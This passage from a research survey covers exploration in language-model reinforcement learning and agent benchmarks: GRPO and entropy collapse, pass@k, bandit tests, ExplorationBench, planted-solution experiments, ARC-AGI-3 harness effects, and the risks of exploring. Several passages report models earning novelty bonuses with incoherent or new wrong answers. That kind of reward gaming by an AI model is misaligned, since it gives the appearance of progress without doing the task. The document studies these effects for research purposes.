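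Random tokens can produce more persistent exploration than random moves in a grid, because the model continues from whatever it has written. One unlikely word early on can lead it to use a different method for the rest of the answer. However, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, only about 1.2% of its answers are correct.

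### Why a group of answers needs variety

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common algorithm for this training. It works like PPO but needs no value function. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

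Suppose one of eight answers is correct and earns 1, while the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answer and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and all advantages are zero.

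If each answer succeeds with probability 1%, a group of eight contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − 0.99⁸ − 0.01⁸, or about 8%. The other 92% of groups give no signal from the task reward, so it takes about 13 groups, or 104 answers, on average to get one useful group. A group of 64 would be useful 47% of the time, but it requires eight times as many answers. At a success rate of 50%, more than 99% of groups of eight are useful.

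*DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system that deals with this by dynamic sampling. The system keeps drawing prompts, discarding every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full. When the developers added dynamic sampling to their other changes, the model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition exam, rose from 42% to 50%. According to Yue and colleagues, however, the method needs three to six times as many samples per batch. It also concentrates training on problems the model sometimes solves, and does not help the model find a first correct answer to problems it has never solved.

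### Entropy collapse

Training tends to reduce the variety of outputs that it depends on for exploration. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, both always correct, and fails the other 60% of the time. In a simplified setting with one choice and a separate score for each method, the average update raises each score in proportion to the method's probability times its advantage. Both methods have the same advantage, so A's score rises three times as fast as B's. After one update with a step size of 1, A is 3.4 times as likely as B instead of 3 times, so B has become rarer relative to A even though it is always correct.

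Researchers measure the loss of variety by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over its answers, and call a rapid fall entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families. Entropy fell by 73% within the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, and by then the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. The relationship between performance R and entropy H fitted the curve

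R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b are constants for each setup. At H = 0 the curve reaches its maximum of b − a, so a model that has used up its entropy has nothing left to gain. On this account, the model pays for performance with entropy.

Later measurements confirm that entropy falls during training, but not that each gain in accuracy requires a fixed loss of entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a search agent whose entropy dropped from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems. Its entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.018 under GRPO with four updates per batch. An entropy of 0.37 corresponds to choosing between two tokens with odds of 88 to 12, and 0.018 to odds of 99.7 to 0.3, although real answers mix near-certain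 tokens with a few uncertain ones. When they instead held entropy near its initial level, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of the model whose entropy had collapsed.

They also tested what causes entropy to collapse. A model that learned only from tokens with advantages of zero or more ended with an entropy of 0.015, while one that learned only from tokens with advantages of zero or less ended at 0.88. Rewarded tokens are mostly ones that were already likely, and making them likelier concentrates the probabilities. Punishing wrong answers tends to take probability away from likely tokens and spread it over the rest. More updates per batch and less varied training problems also made the collapse worse.

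### Temperature, entropy bonuses and looser clipping

The simplest remedy is to sample at a higher temperature T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 1.2 raises the less likely token's probability to 2.1%. A higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely at every step of a long answer, and Yue and colleagues found that the base model performed worse at temperatures above 1.

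Raising the temperature can't fully restore lost variety either. In another test, Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched its entropy before training. This slightly increased the number of problems it solved over many tries, but the original model still solved more. Temperature only rescales the model's existing probabilities, so a method that training has made extremely unlikely stays rare.

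An entropy bonus is hard to tune for language models because a small coefficient has no effect, while a large one makes entropy rise rapidly. An adaptive version applies the bonus only when entropy is below a target, which the designer must still choose. It increases the coefficient a little after each step below the target and decreases it after each step above.

Looser clipping changes a limit in the update rule. PPO and GRPO compare each token's new probability with its old one and stop rewarding an increase once the ratio passes 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2 and is unrelated to the ε in ε-greedy. As *DAPO* points out, a token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to about 0.012 per batch, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit unchanged. A token whose probability rose by the maximum in every batch would then go from 1% to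 50% in 16 batches instead of 22. Adding this change raised the model's score by two points, compared with eight for dynamic sampling, though the gains may depend on the order of the additions.

The lower limit stops training from reducing a token's probability too much in one batch. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

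Cui and colleagues instead limit updates on tokens that are both likely and strongly rewarded. Their Clip-Cov method blocks some of these updates, and their KL-Cov method penalises large changes. *Recipe*, a page from the training software verl, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Jin and colleagues compared these remedies on the same model. Accuracy in the table is the average over 64 answers per problem, and pass@64 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 64. All figures except entropy are percentages.

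| Training | Entropy | Maths accuracy | Maths pass@64 | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 | 3.6 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 6.3 |
| Looser upper clipping | 0.54 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 7.9 |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 7.6 |

The model with looser clipping had 30 times the entropy of the one with plain GRPO, but their maths accuracy differed by only one point. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the maths results average five benchmarks, two of which have only 30 problems. The remedies helped when the model had 64 tries, where variety should matter, but they roughly halved accuracy on coding, which none of these models had trained on. Entropy collapse also made the model more confident in right and wrong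 answers alike, so its confidence was less useful for telling them apart.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer methods. A model whose entropy fell close to zero early in training still solved 71.0% of the 500 maths problems in MATH500, and preserving more entropy did not reliably help. The Clip-Cov method had the highest average accuracy with 3-billion-parameter models but failed completely with 7 billion parameters, where accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. The answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final result in the required form. Nearly every answer in a group was wrong, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn from. A model can therefore lose its training signal when its answers are varied but incoherent, as well as when they vary too little.

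### Rewarding sets of answers and unusual answers

Training can also reward a set of answers. Under a pass@k objective, k answers earn a reward together if at least one is correct. If each succeeds independently with probability p, the expected reward is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With k = 8, raising the chance p that a single answer is correct from 1% to 2% adds about 7 percentage points to pass@8, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.06. The objective therefore shifts training toward problems the model rarely solves, and it offers little extra reward for using the same successful method in all eight answers. A model that is right half the time already has a pass@8 of 99.6%, so the objective does little to make single answers more reliable. If all k answers are wrong, the reward is still zero.

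Count bonuses need something that recurs. Two long responses are almost never identical, but their final answers do recur. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that favour final answers the model has rarely given during training, or ones that differ from others in the same batch, and attributes better accuracy and less entropy collapse to them. Such a bonus can provide a signal even when every answer is wrong. But most problems have many more wrong answers than right ones, so the model could also earn the bonus by giving new wrong answers.

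Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, look for novelty in the model's internal representations instead. They average the activations in several layers over an answer and use the RND error on these averages as the novelty. Leaving aside a penalty for excessive length, the reward is

r = r_correct + λ × novelty, with the second term only for correct answers

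where r_correct is 1 or −1. When they gave the bonus to all answers, training became unstable, because the model could earn it with novel garbage. The restriction prevents this, but it also means that the bonus cannot help directly with a problem the model has never solved.

Even with this restriction, adding the bonus to ordinary training made answers more diverse but slightly reduced maths performance, and it damaged general knowledge. The checker tests only maths, so it cannot detect what the model forgets elsewhere. Punjwani and Goldblum therefore separate the two jobs, much as Go-Explore first finds successful routes and then trains a policy to reproduce them:

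1. Train an explorer, a copy of the model, with the novelty bonus.
2. Keep only its correct, complete answers without repetition loops, one per problem and at most 500 in all.
3. Train a second copy, the student, to imitate those answers.
4. Train the student further by reinforcement learning for correctness alone.

With 200 updates for the explorer and 100 for the student, the method beat 300 updates of *DAPO*'s algorithm on three models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. It also beat 1,200 updates of that algorithm, on single answers and over 64 tries. Splitting the same budget among several explorers and rounds improved results further, up to about three explorers and four rounds. All the training was on maths, and it is not known whether the student benefits as much in larger models.

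Other methods change where the search begins. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) has another model write the opening of a solution and the trained model complete it. In the example with 20 steps, a correct opening of ten steps would raise the chance of success from 1.2% to 11%, and the share of useful groups of eight from 9% to 60%. The trained model must still learn to find such openings on its own. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) adds instructions to the prompt during exploration, then trains the model to give the successful answers without those instructions.

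### Does training find new solutions or sharpen old ones?

Yue and colleagues argue that current RLVR mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. They compared models before and after training on maths, coding and visual reasoning, and gave each up to 1,024 tries per problem. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of tries grew. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 821 others:

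| GRPO updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both trends can occur at once because pass@1 and pass@256 are averaged over different problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of tries and another in 1%. Its average pass@1 is 10.5% and its average pass@256 is 96%. If training changes the rates to 90% and 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 51% because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 tries.

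The sets of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results, so Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

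Six training algorithms, including *DAPO*'s with its looser clipping, gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when given many tries. A penalty for moving away from the base model did not preserve the base model's coverage and considerably lowered pass@128. In contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's answers outperformed its base model at every number of tries, presumably because those answers contained methods it would not have sampled.

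Several studies dispute how general this narrowing is. Punjwani and Goldblum cite work in which prolonged training expanded the set of problems a model could solve, and other work in which models learned new skills by combining old ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, an ordered sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table had 450 updates, and they leave open whether much more training would reverse the trend. Longer training alone may not be enough, since ordinary training did not catch up with Punjwani and Goldblum's method even with four times as many updates.

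Jin and colleagues' results are also more mixed. With GRPO training, pass@64 rose from 33% to 57% on AIME 2025 (seven more of the 30 problems) but fell from 96% to 91% on MATH500. Sixty-four tries may be too few for the base model to catch up, so these results don't refute Yue and colleagues, but they do show that which model does better can depend on the benchmark and the number of tries.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 tries in a row, so pass@256 can't distinguish a missing ability from a rare one. Raising that success rate to 50% would matter a great deal to a user, even if the model could already find the solution occasionally. *BODHI* (2026) also points out that answers can differ in variable names or the order of terms and still follow the same reasoning. Higher entropy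 or more distinct texts therefore don't prove that a model has explored more methods.

The evidence for sharpening is strongest for ordinary RLVR with a few hundred updates on open models of up to 32 billion parameters. It does not establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general or for much larger training runs. Yue and colleagues suggest better exploration strategies and longer interaction as ways past the limit they observed. In their experiments, the model wrote one complete answer and received one verdict, so it could not try something, see what happened and revise its approach.

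## How well do language-model agents explore unfamiliar environments?

A language model can explore an environment without changes to its weights. Its prompt lists its past actions and their results, and the model uses this record to write its next action. Its exploration bias then comes from its earlier training, the prompt, and the harness, which is the software that passes observations and actions between the model and the environment.

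### Bandit tests

Krishnamurthy and colleagues carried out an early test in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024). As Harris and Slivkins summarise it in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), models such as GPT-4 failed at simple bandit problems when the prompt listed every past pull, but could succeed when it gave a short summary for each arm.

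Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied how language-model agents fail to explore. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on bandits with ten arms and 50 steps. When the models could reason in writing before each choice, the smallest tried four arms on average and the other two tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 2.5. The models mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten steps and kept to the best one they had found. A random agent would have tried 99.5% of the arms in 50 steps.

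The smallest model also tended to copy frequent actions from its record. When the record contained many repetitions of one action, the model chose that action up to 96% of the time, even if the reward was low. The largest model did this only 14% of the time but was greedy instead.

Schmied and colleagues then told the largest model to calculate every arm's UCB index and pull the arm with the highest index. It identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. Even when it did, it usually pulled the best of the arms it had already tried (58% of the time in the results, 64% in the introduction) and pulled the right arm only 21% of the time. These two arms can differ only while some arm is still untried, so the model was pulling a familiar arm after calculating that it should try a new one. When the experimenters made it try every arm once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB.

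Training can reduce this greediness or make it worse. Schmied and colleagues found that adding a bonus for untried arms to reinforcement learning raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70%. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on bandits with five arms. One version used the bandit's own reward, and another gave the model 1 whenever it chose the same arm as UCB and 0 otherwise. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model over 64 runs of 300 steps. The last column is the share of runs with a suffix failure from step 150 on.

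| Agent | Average reward | Greedy choices | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 65% | 0% |
| Trained on the bandit's reward | 1.01 | 92% | 4.7% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 97% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 95% | 4.7% |
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 98% | 25% |

Both kinds of training raised the average reward, but both also produced runs in which the model permanently stopped choosing the best arm. This happened in six runs for the model trained to match UCB and in three for UCB itself, a difference that could easily be chance. It never happened with the untrained model, and the difference between six runs and none is less likely to be chance. The untrained model was hardly a better explorer, though, since it kept returning to the best arm only because it made so many non-greedy choices.

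The written reasoning of the model trained to match UCB suggests why it gave up. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average, and in 98% of its explanations the model used a slightly different bonus:

- UCB: C × √(ln t / N)
- the model: C × √(ln(N + 1) / N)

Here N is the number of times the arm has been pulled, t is the total number of pulls across all arms, and C is 0.5 for the UCB agent. For an arm with two pulls, the UCB bonus grows from 0.70 at step 50 to 0.84 at step 300, so the agent eventually tries the arm again. The model's bonus stays at 0.37 no matter how long the arm goes unpulled, so after two unlucky pulls the model can stop trying the arm for good. Chen and colleagues explain that UCB mostly picks the greedy arm late in a run, so the model could get most of its training reward by being greedy.

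Harris and Slivkins tested exploitation and exploration separately. For exploitation, they gave models a complete record of five arms and asked which had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose wrongly, especially when the record was long or the averages were close. GPT-5 mini was always right. The failure in 2024 was therefore partly an inability to read the record. Models still struggled with harder versions. When the best action depended on a description of the situation, a simple linear regression was right about 70% of the time and beat every configuration of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o they tried, even though the rewards were not linear.

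In one study of exploration, models picked a few promising options from a very large set, and a UCB algorithm then learned which of these was best. In one test, the options were 1,682 films and the rewards came from a user's ratings. When the algorithm had ten films to choose from, the total reward over 1,000 rounds was 735 with Mistral-7B's picks and 672 with Qwen-2.5's, compared with 570 with random picks. Models can pick promising films because they recognize names and know something about films from their training text. The same reliance on names misled the models that Austin and colleagues tested with false labels on the arms.

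### Two worlds with a false manual

It is hard to tell whether an agent has discovered something or recalled it from training. *ExplorationBench* (2026) therefore uses two artificial worlds whose rules contradict what a model would predict. AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 hidden rules, and AlienLogic is a system for logical proofs with 24. In AlienCode, for example, the instruction to print 100 prints 127, and one command counts positions from one although the manual describes it as counting from zero.

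The test has four steps:

1. The agent receives the false manual and a fixed set of worked examples.
2. It explores for four rounds by writing programs or proofs of its own and reading the results. In AlienCode it has 48 attempts in total.
3. After the examples and after each round, a copy of the agent states the rules it believes in and solves 70 new tasks without access to the world.
4. A program checks every answer, and the tester discards the copy so that the test teaches the agent nothing.

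Ten systems each had three runs per world. Each system's main score is the final accuracy of its best run. The table also gives the other runs' results in AlienCode and the accuracy when the system received all the true rules at the start.

| System | AlienCode, best run | AlienCode, mean | AlienCode, worst run | AlienCode, given the rules | AlienLogic, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 49.0% | 85.2% | 79.5% |
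| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% | 69.5% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.0% | 39.7% | 6.2% | 79.5% | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0% | 38.7% | 5.7% | 53.8% | 74.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 69.0% | 53.2% | 37.1% | 52.4% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.7% | 64.0% | 61.4% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Hy4 preview | 63.3% | 30.2% | 1.4% | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.5% | 46.3% | 23.3% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 40.0% | 24.8% | 4.8% | 62.9% | 69.0% |
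| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.9% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 39.0% | 75.2% |

The agents learned from exploring. Before exploration, no run solved more than 15.7% of the AlienCode tasks. When agents had the same number of turns to think but no access to the world, they solved only 0.5% to 11.0%.

Luck mattered a lot. Kimi K3's final scores in AlienCode differed by as much as 73.3 points between runs, although every run used at least 45 of its 48 attempts. When the same copy of an agent answered the tasks again, its score typically varied by less than five points, so the difference arose during exploration. Scores rose in jumps. Two rules about positions matter in 51 of the 70 tasks, and 12 of the 13 largest jumps came in a round when the agent first stated one of these rules correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol found both rules with a single program and rose from 11.0% to 81.9% in one round. Scores could also fall with further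 exploration, and six of the 30 AlienCode runs ended at least three points below an earlier score.

The systems' rankings in the two worlds barely agree, with a rank correlation of 0.35. This is only weak evidence that exploration ability depends on the task, because with ten systems the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Eight of the ten also scored within about seven points of each other in AlienLogic, where runs of a single system differed by up to 21 points, so the order there is largely due to chance.

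*ExplorationBench* also tests whether it matters who designs the experiments. In a replay, the agent received the programs from its best run, with their results, but could not choose what to test next. Median accuracy in AlienCode was 67.4% in the original runs, 41.2% in the replays and 5.7% with a fixed set of programs given to every system. The paper concludes that exploration works best when the agent designs its own experiments.

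The comparison uses the best of three original runs but only a single replay, which favours the original runs. Using each system's average over its three runs, the median is 43.0%, barely above the replays. Three replays of the same programs by Hy4 preview ended at 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7%. The results therefore show clearly that good experiments beat fixed ones, but they don't show how much agents gain from choosing the experiments themselves. In AlienLogic, the original runs and the replays were about equal.

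Agents sometimes failed to use rules they had found. In AlienCode, they solved only 73.4% of the tasks for which they had correctly stated every required rule. Practice seemed to help, because agents that explored and then received the rules usually did better than those that received the rules first. In AlienLogic, agents given the rules solved 96–100% of the tasks, so the main difficulty there was discovering the rules.

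### When the rules change without notice

The rules in *ExplorationBench* stay the same throughout, whereas *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a rule changes. The agent handles a series of cases from fields such as finance or healthcare. Each case consists of several numbers, and a hidden rule determines which of four responses is best. Before each batch of cases, the agent can make up test cases and see how well every response would do. At some point the rule changes without notice. A number that used to matter is replaced by another, and the effect of a second number is reversed.

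A score of 0% corresponds to random choice and 100% to the best possible choices. All eight models stayed below 70%:

| Model | Score | Test cases tried | Changes identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 13 | 10.3% |
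| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 5 | 6.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of exploration matters more than the quantity. In support of this, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried the most cases of the top three models and repeated the most tests after the change, but scored the lowest of the three. Among the other five models, however, those that tried more cases always scored higher. Across all eight, the rank correlation between test cases and score is 0.90. The correlation between changes identified and score is also 0.90, so the table does not show that either measure predicts success better. Both may simply reflect how capable each model is.

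Two further experiments help explain the causes. By default, the harness removes finished cases from the prompt, so the agent has to rely on its own tests. In the first experiment, finished cases stayed in the prompt and scores rose by 9.4 points on average, so many models could have used more evidence than they collected. Qwen3.8-27B, however, sharply cut back its own tests and did worse. In the second experiment, the rule never changed, and scores rose by 6.2 points on average and by 14.7 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The weakest models gained less than one point because they had hardly learned the original rule.

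### Finding information and ignoring it

An agent can also come across useful information and do nothing with it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in the environments of three existing benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench, where agents fix faults in software, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage things like emails and calendars, it was a command listed in the help text. They then measured how often an agent saw that the solution existed and how often it opened or used it:

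| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Command A Reasoning. In 97.5% of AppWorld runs, gpt-oss-120b saw the help text stating that the command returned the complete solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs.

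Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability environmental curiosity. Their measure cannot distinguish a lack of curiosity from other reasons for leaving the solution alone. For example, an agent might avoid a file called "solution" because it assumes the file is an answer key it is not supposed to read, which would be good behaviour. To rule out this explanation, a tester would need to plant useful information that doesn't look like cheating.

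The setup made a large difference. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used a solution it had seen in 46% of Terminal-Bench runs instead of 18%. Prompts that told agents to investigate the files they found also helped, and the best of these prompts also gave the best results on the original benchmark. In SWE-Bench, however, a special file-editing tool made agents less likely to look at the solution but better at the task. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with such a tool start editing straight away instead of looking around. An agent can therefore explore less and still perform better when its usual routine suits the task.

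Training had a similar effect. A model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks solved 44% of them on the first attempt, compared with 35% for one trained on a broader set of command-line tasks. With ten attempts, the broadly trained model did slightly better (69% against 66%), and it was also more likely to use the planted solution.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, likewise found that success at a task is a poor guide to what an agent has learned. They had agents attempt tasks in text-based games and then answer questions about the rooms and objects. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B completed 34% and answered 59%. GPT-5.1 did worst on hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked, which an agent can only discover by trying to open it. However, the comparison may favour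 agents that saw less, because when an agent had no chance to learn a fact, the correct answer is that the question cannot be answered, and this may be easier to get right.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of visual games that come without instructions. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), agents must work out what the controls do, infer the goal from sparse feedback, and plan a series of actions. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones, so discoveries remain useful. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes the benchmark's aim as measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

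The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. In the form that *Schema* (2026) gives, level l has weight l and earns

l × min(1.15, (h/a)²)

if the agent completes it, where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the agent's number. The sum is divided by the total weight of all levels, and it cannot exceed the share of that weight which the agent completed. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. An agent that completes three levels, matching the human on the first two and taking twice as many actions on the third, scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%.

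Squaring the ratio of human to agent actions heavily penalizes slow exploration. An agent that completes every level but takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%. A score near zero may therefore mean either that the agent never worked out the rules or that it needed far too many experiments to do so.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has published these results on games it keeps out of public release. They come from the April 2026 revision of its paper and from its posts *Claude Opus 5* (July) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September):

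| Date of result | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, at launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

The last two results come from the same model on the same day, so the 37-point difference cannot come from a change in the model's weights. The foundation compares models using the standard harness, which is the same for all providers. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's context, which is the text it can take into account when it chooses an action. For an agent that learns only from its record, context management can determine whether it remembers an earlier experiment. A tester who saw only one of the scores would get a very different impression of how well the model explores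 depending on which score it was.

Harnesses from other developers also produce high scores. *OPINE-World* (2026) reports 78.4% for its own system on the benchmark's community leaderboard in July 2026, and 85.1% for an NVIDIA system using GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not directly comparable with the official ones, because outside developers generally have access only to the 25 public games. The underlying model also matters. *OPINE-World* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.6 times as high as Claude Opus 4.8, although the two used different reasoning settings. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) points out that changing a game's description or leaving out its images creates a different environment, so a fair comparison of agents has to keep both fixed.

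The public games may also be a poor test of exploration. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, claims that simple strategies are enough for all 25 of them, including ten that need only a single blind step. Each game has about seven levels, so "enough" presumably means enough to make some progress, not to finish the game. The criticism does not cover the games used for the official scores.

### Which weaknesses recur, and which depend on the setup

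The most common weakness is failing to use available information. Gemma 2 calculated which arm to try and then pulled another, agents in AlienCode stated rules correctly but misapplied them, and agents in AppWorld did not use a labelled solution. These failures may have different causes, since applying a rule in a program takes skill, while trying an untried arm only requires the agent to follow its own calculation.

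Stopping too early is less widespread. It was severe in the Gemma 2 models, and the weaker models in *AdaExploreBench* tried only a handful of test cases, although they could have tried more. The three strongest models tried about 90 to 110. Their remaining problems had more to do with choosing informative tests and noticing that old results no longer applied.

Two early findings clearly no longer hold for newer models. GPT-5 mini's perfect score shows that a model can now read a simple bandit record without a summary. The near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 at launch are also out of date. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described the benchmark as the only general test of agents that AI had not yet largely solved, but six months later GPT-6 Astra almost reached the maximum score with a suitable harness. It is less clear whether frontier models still leave arms untried. GPT-5 mini's evaluation did not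 test this, because the record already contained pulls of every arm.

A better model can also make an existing exploration strategy work. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) built a posterior sampling agent from three language models. One writes a plausible hypothesis about the environment, another acts on it for an episode, and a third updates a written summary of what the agent has learned and what remains uncertain. In an environment with chance events, the agent's regret kept growing in proportion to time with GPT-4o. With o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, regret was about as low as with the classic posterior sampling algorithm. The agent still did worse in larger environments with chance events, where the models planned poorly.

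## Which dangers come from exploration, and can tests reveal them before deployment?

In most of the experiments so far, bad exploration only lowered an agent's reward and lengthened its training, because researchers can reset a simulator after any mistake. Outside a simulator, an agent can also do damage while it tries things out. A novelty bonus can lead it into places where it isn't supposed to go. An agent that explores too little can keep acting on a false belief that a single test would have corrected. Turning exploration down reduces the damage from trial and error but makes false beliefs last longer, so no single setting removes all of these dangers.

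### Harm done while trying things

Suppose a robot must walk 20 steps along the edge of a cliff. It can move in four directions and uses ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, so it acts at random with probability 0.1 at each step. One random action in four takes it over the edge, so the risk per step is 0.1 × ¼ = 2.5%. The chance of surviving all 20 steps is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, so the robot falls in about 40% of its walks. Perfect value estimates would not reduce this risk, because ε-greedy does not use them when it acts at random.

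With ε = 0.01, the robot would still fall in about 5% of its walks. Keeping one row away from the edge works better, because the robot then falls only if it makes two wrong moves in a row, assuming it steps back whenever it reaches the edge. Even with ε = 0.1, it falls in about 1.2% of walks.

Whether the robot learns to keep away from the edge depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates each action's value as if the robot will act greedily from then on. Its estimates leave out future random steps, so the shortest path, along the edge, looks best. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, learns from the action the robot actually takes next, so its estimates include the falls that random steps cause.

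*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this difference with a flask of whisky. Drinking it gives the agent a reward of 5 but then makes it act at random 90% of the time, so it has difficulty reaching a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, learned to drink the whisky when it used the Q-learning update and to walk around the flask when it used the Sarsa update.

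An optimistic agent that stores a separate value for every state and action treats each untried action as good, so it may step off the cliff once in each of the 20 edge cells and then never again. It would fall about 20 times over 1,000 walks, compared with about 400 times for the ε-greedy robot at ε = 0.1. This is a large improvement in a simulator. But if one fall destroys the robot, both strategies are unacceptable, and the robot needs information about the cliff before its first walk.

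### New places that are off limits

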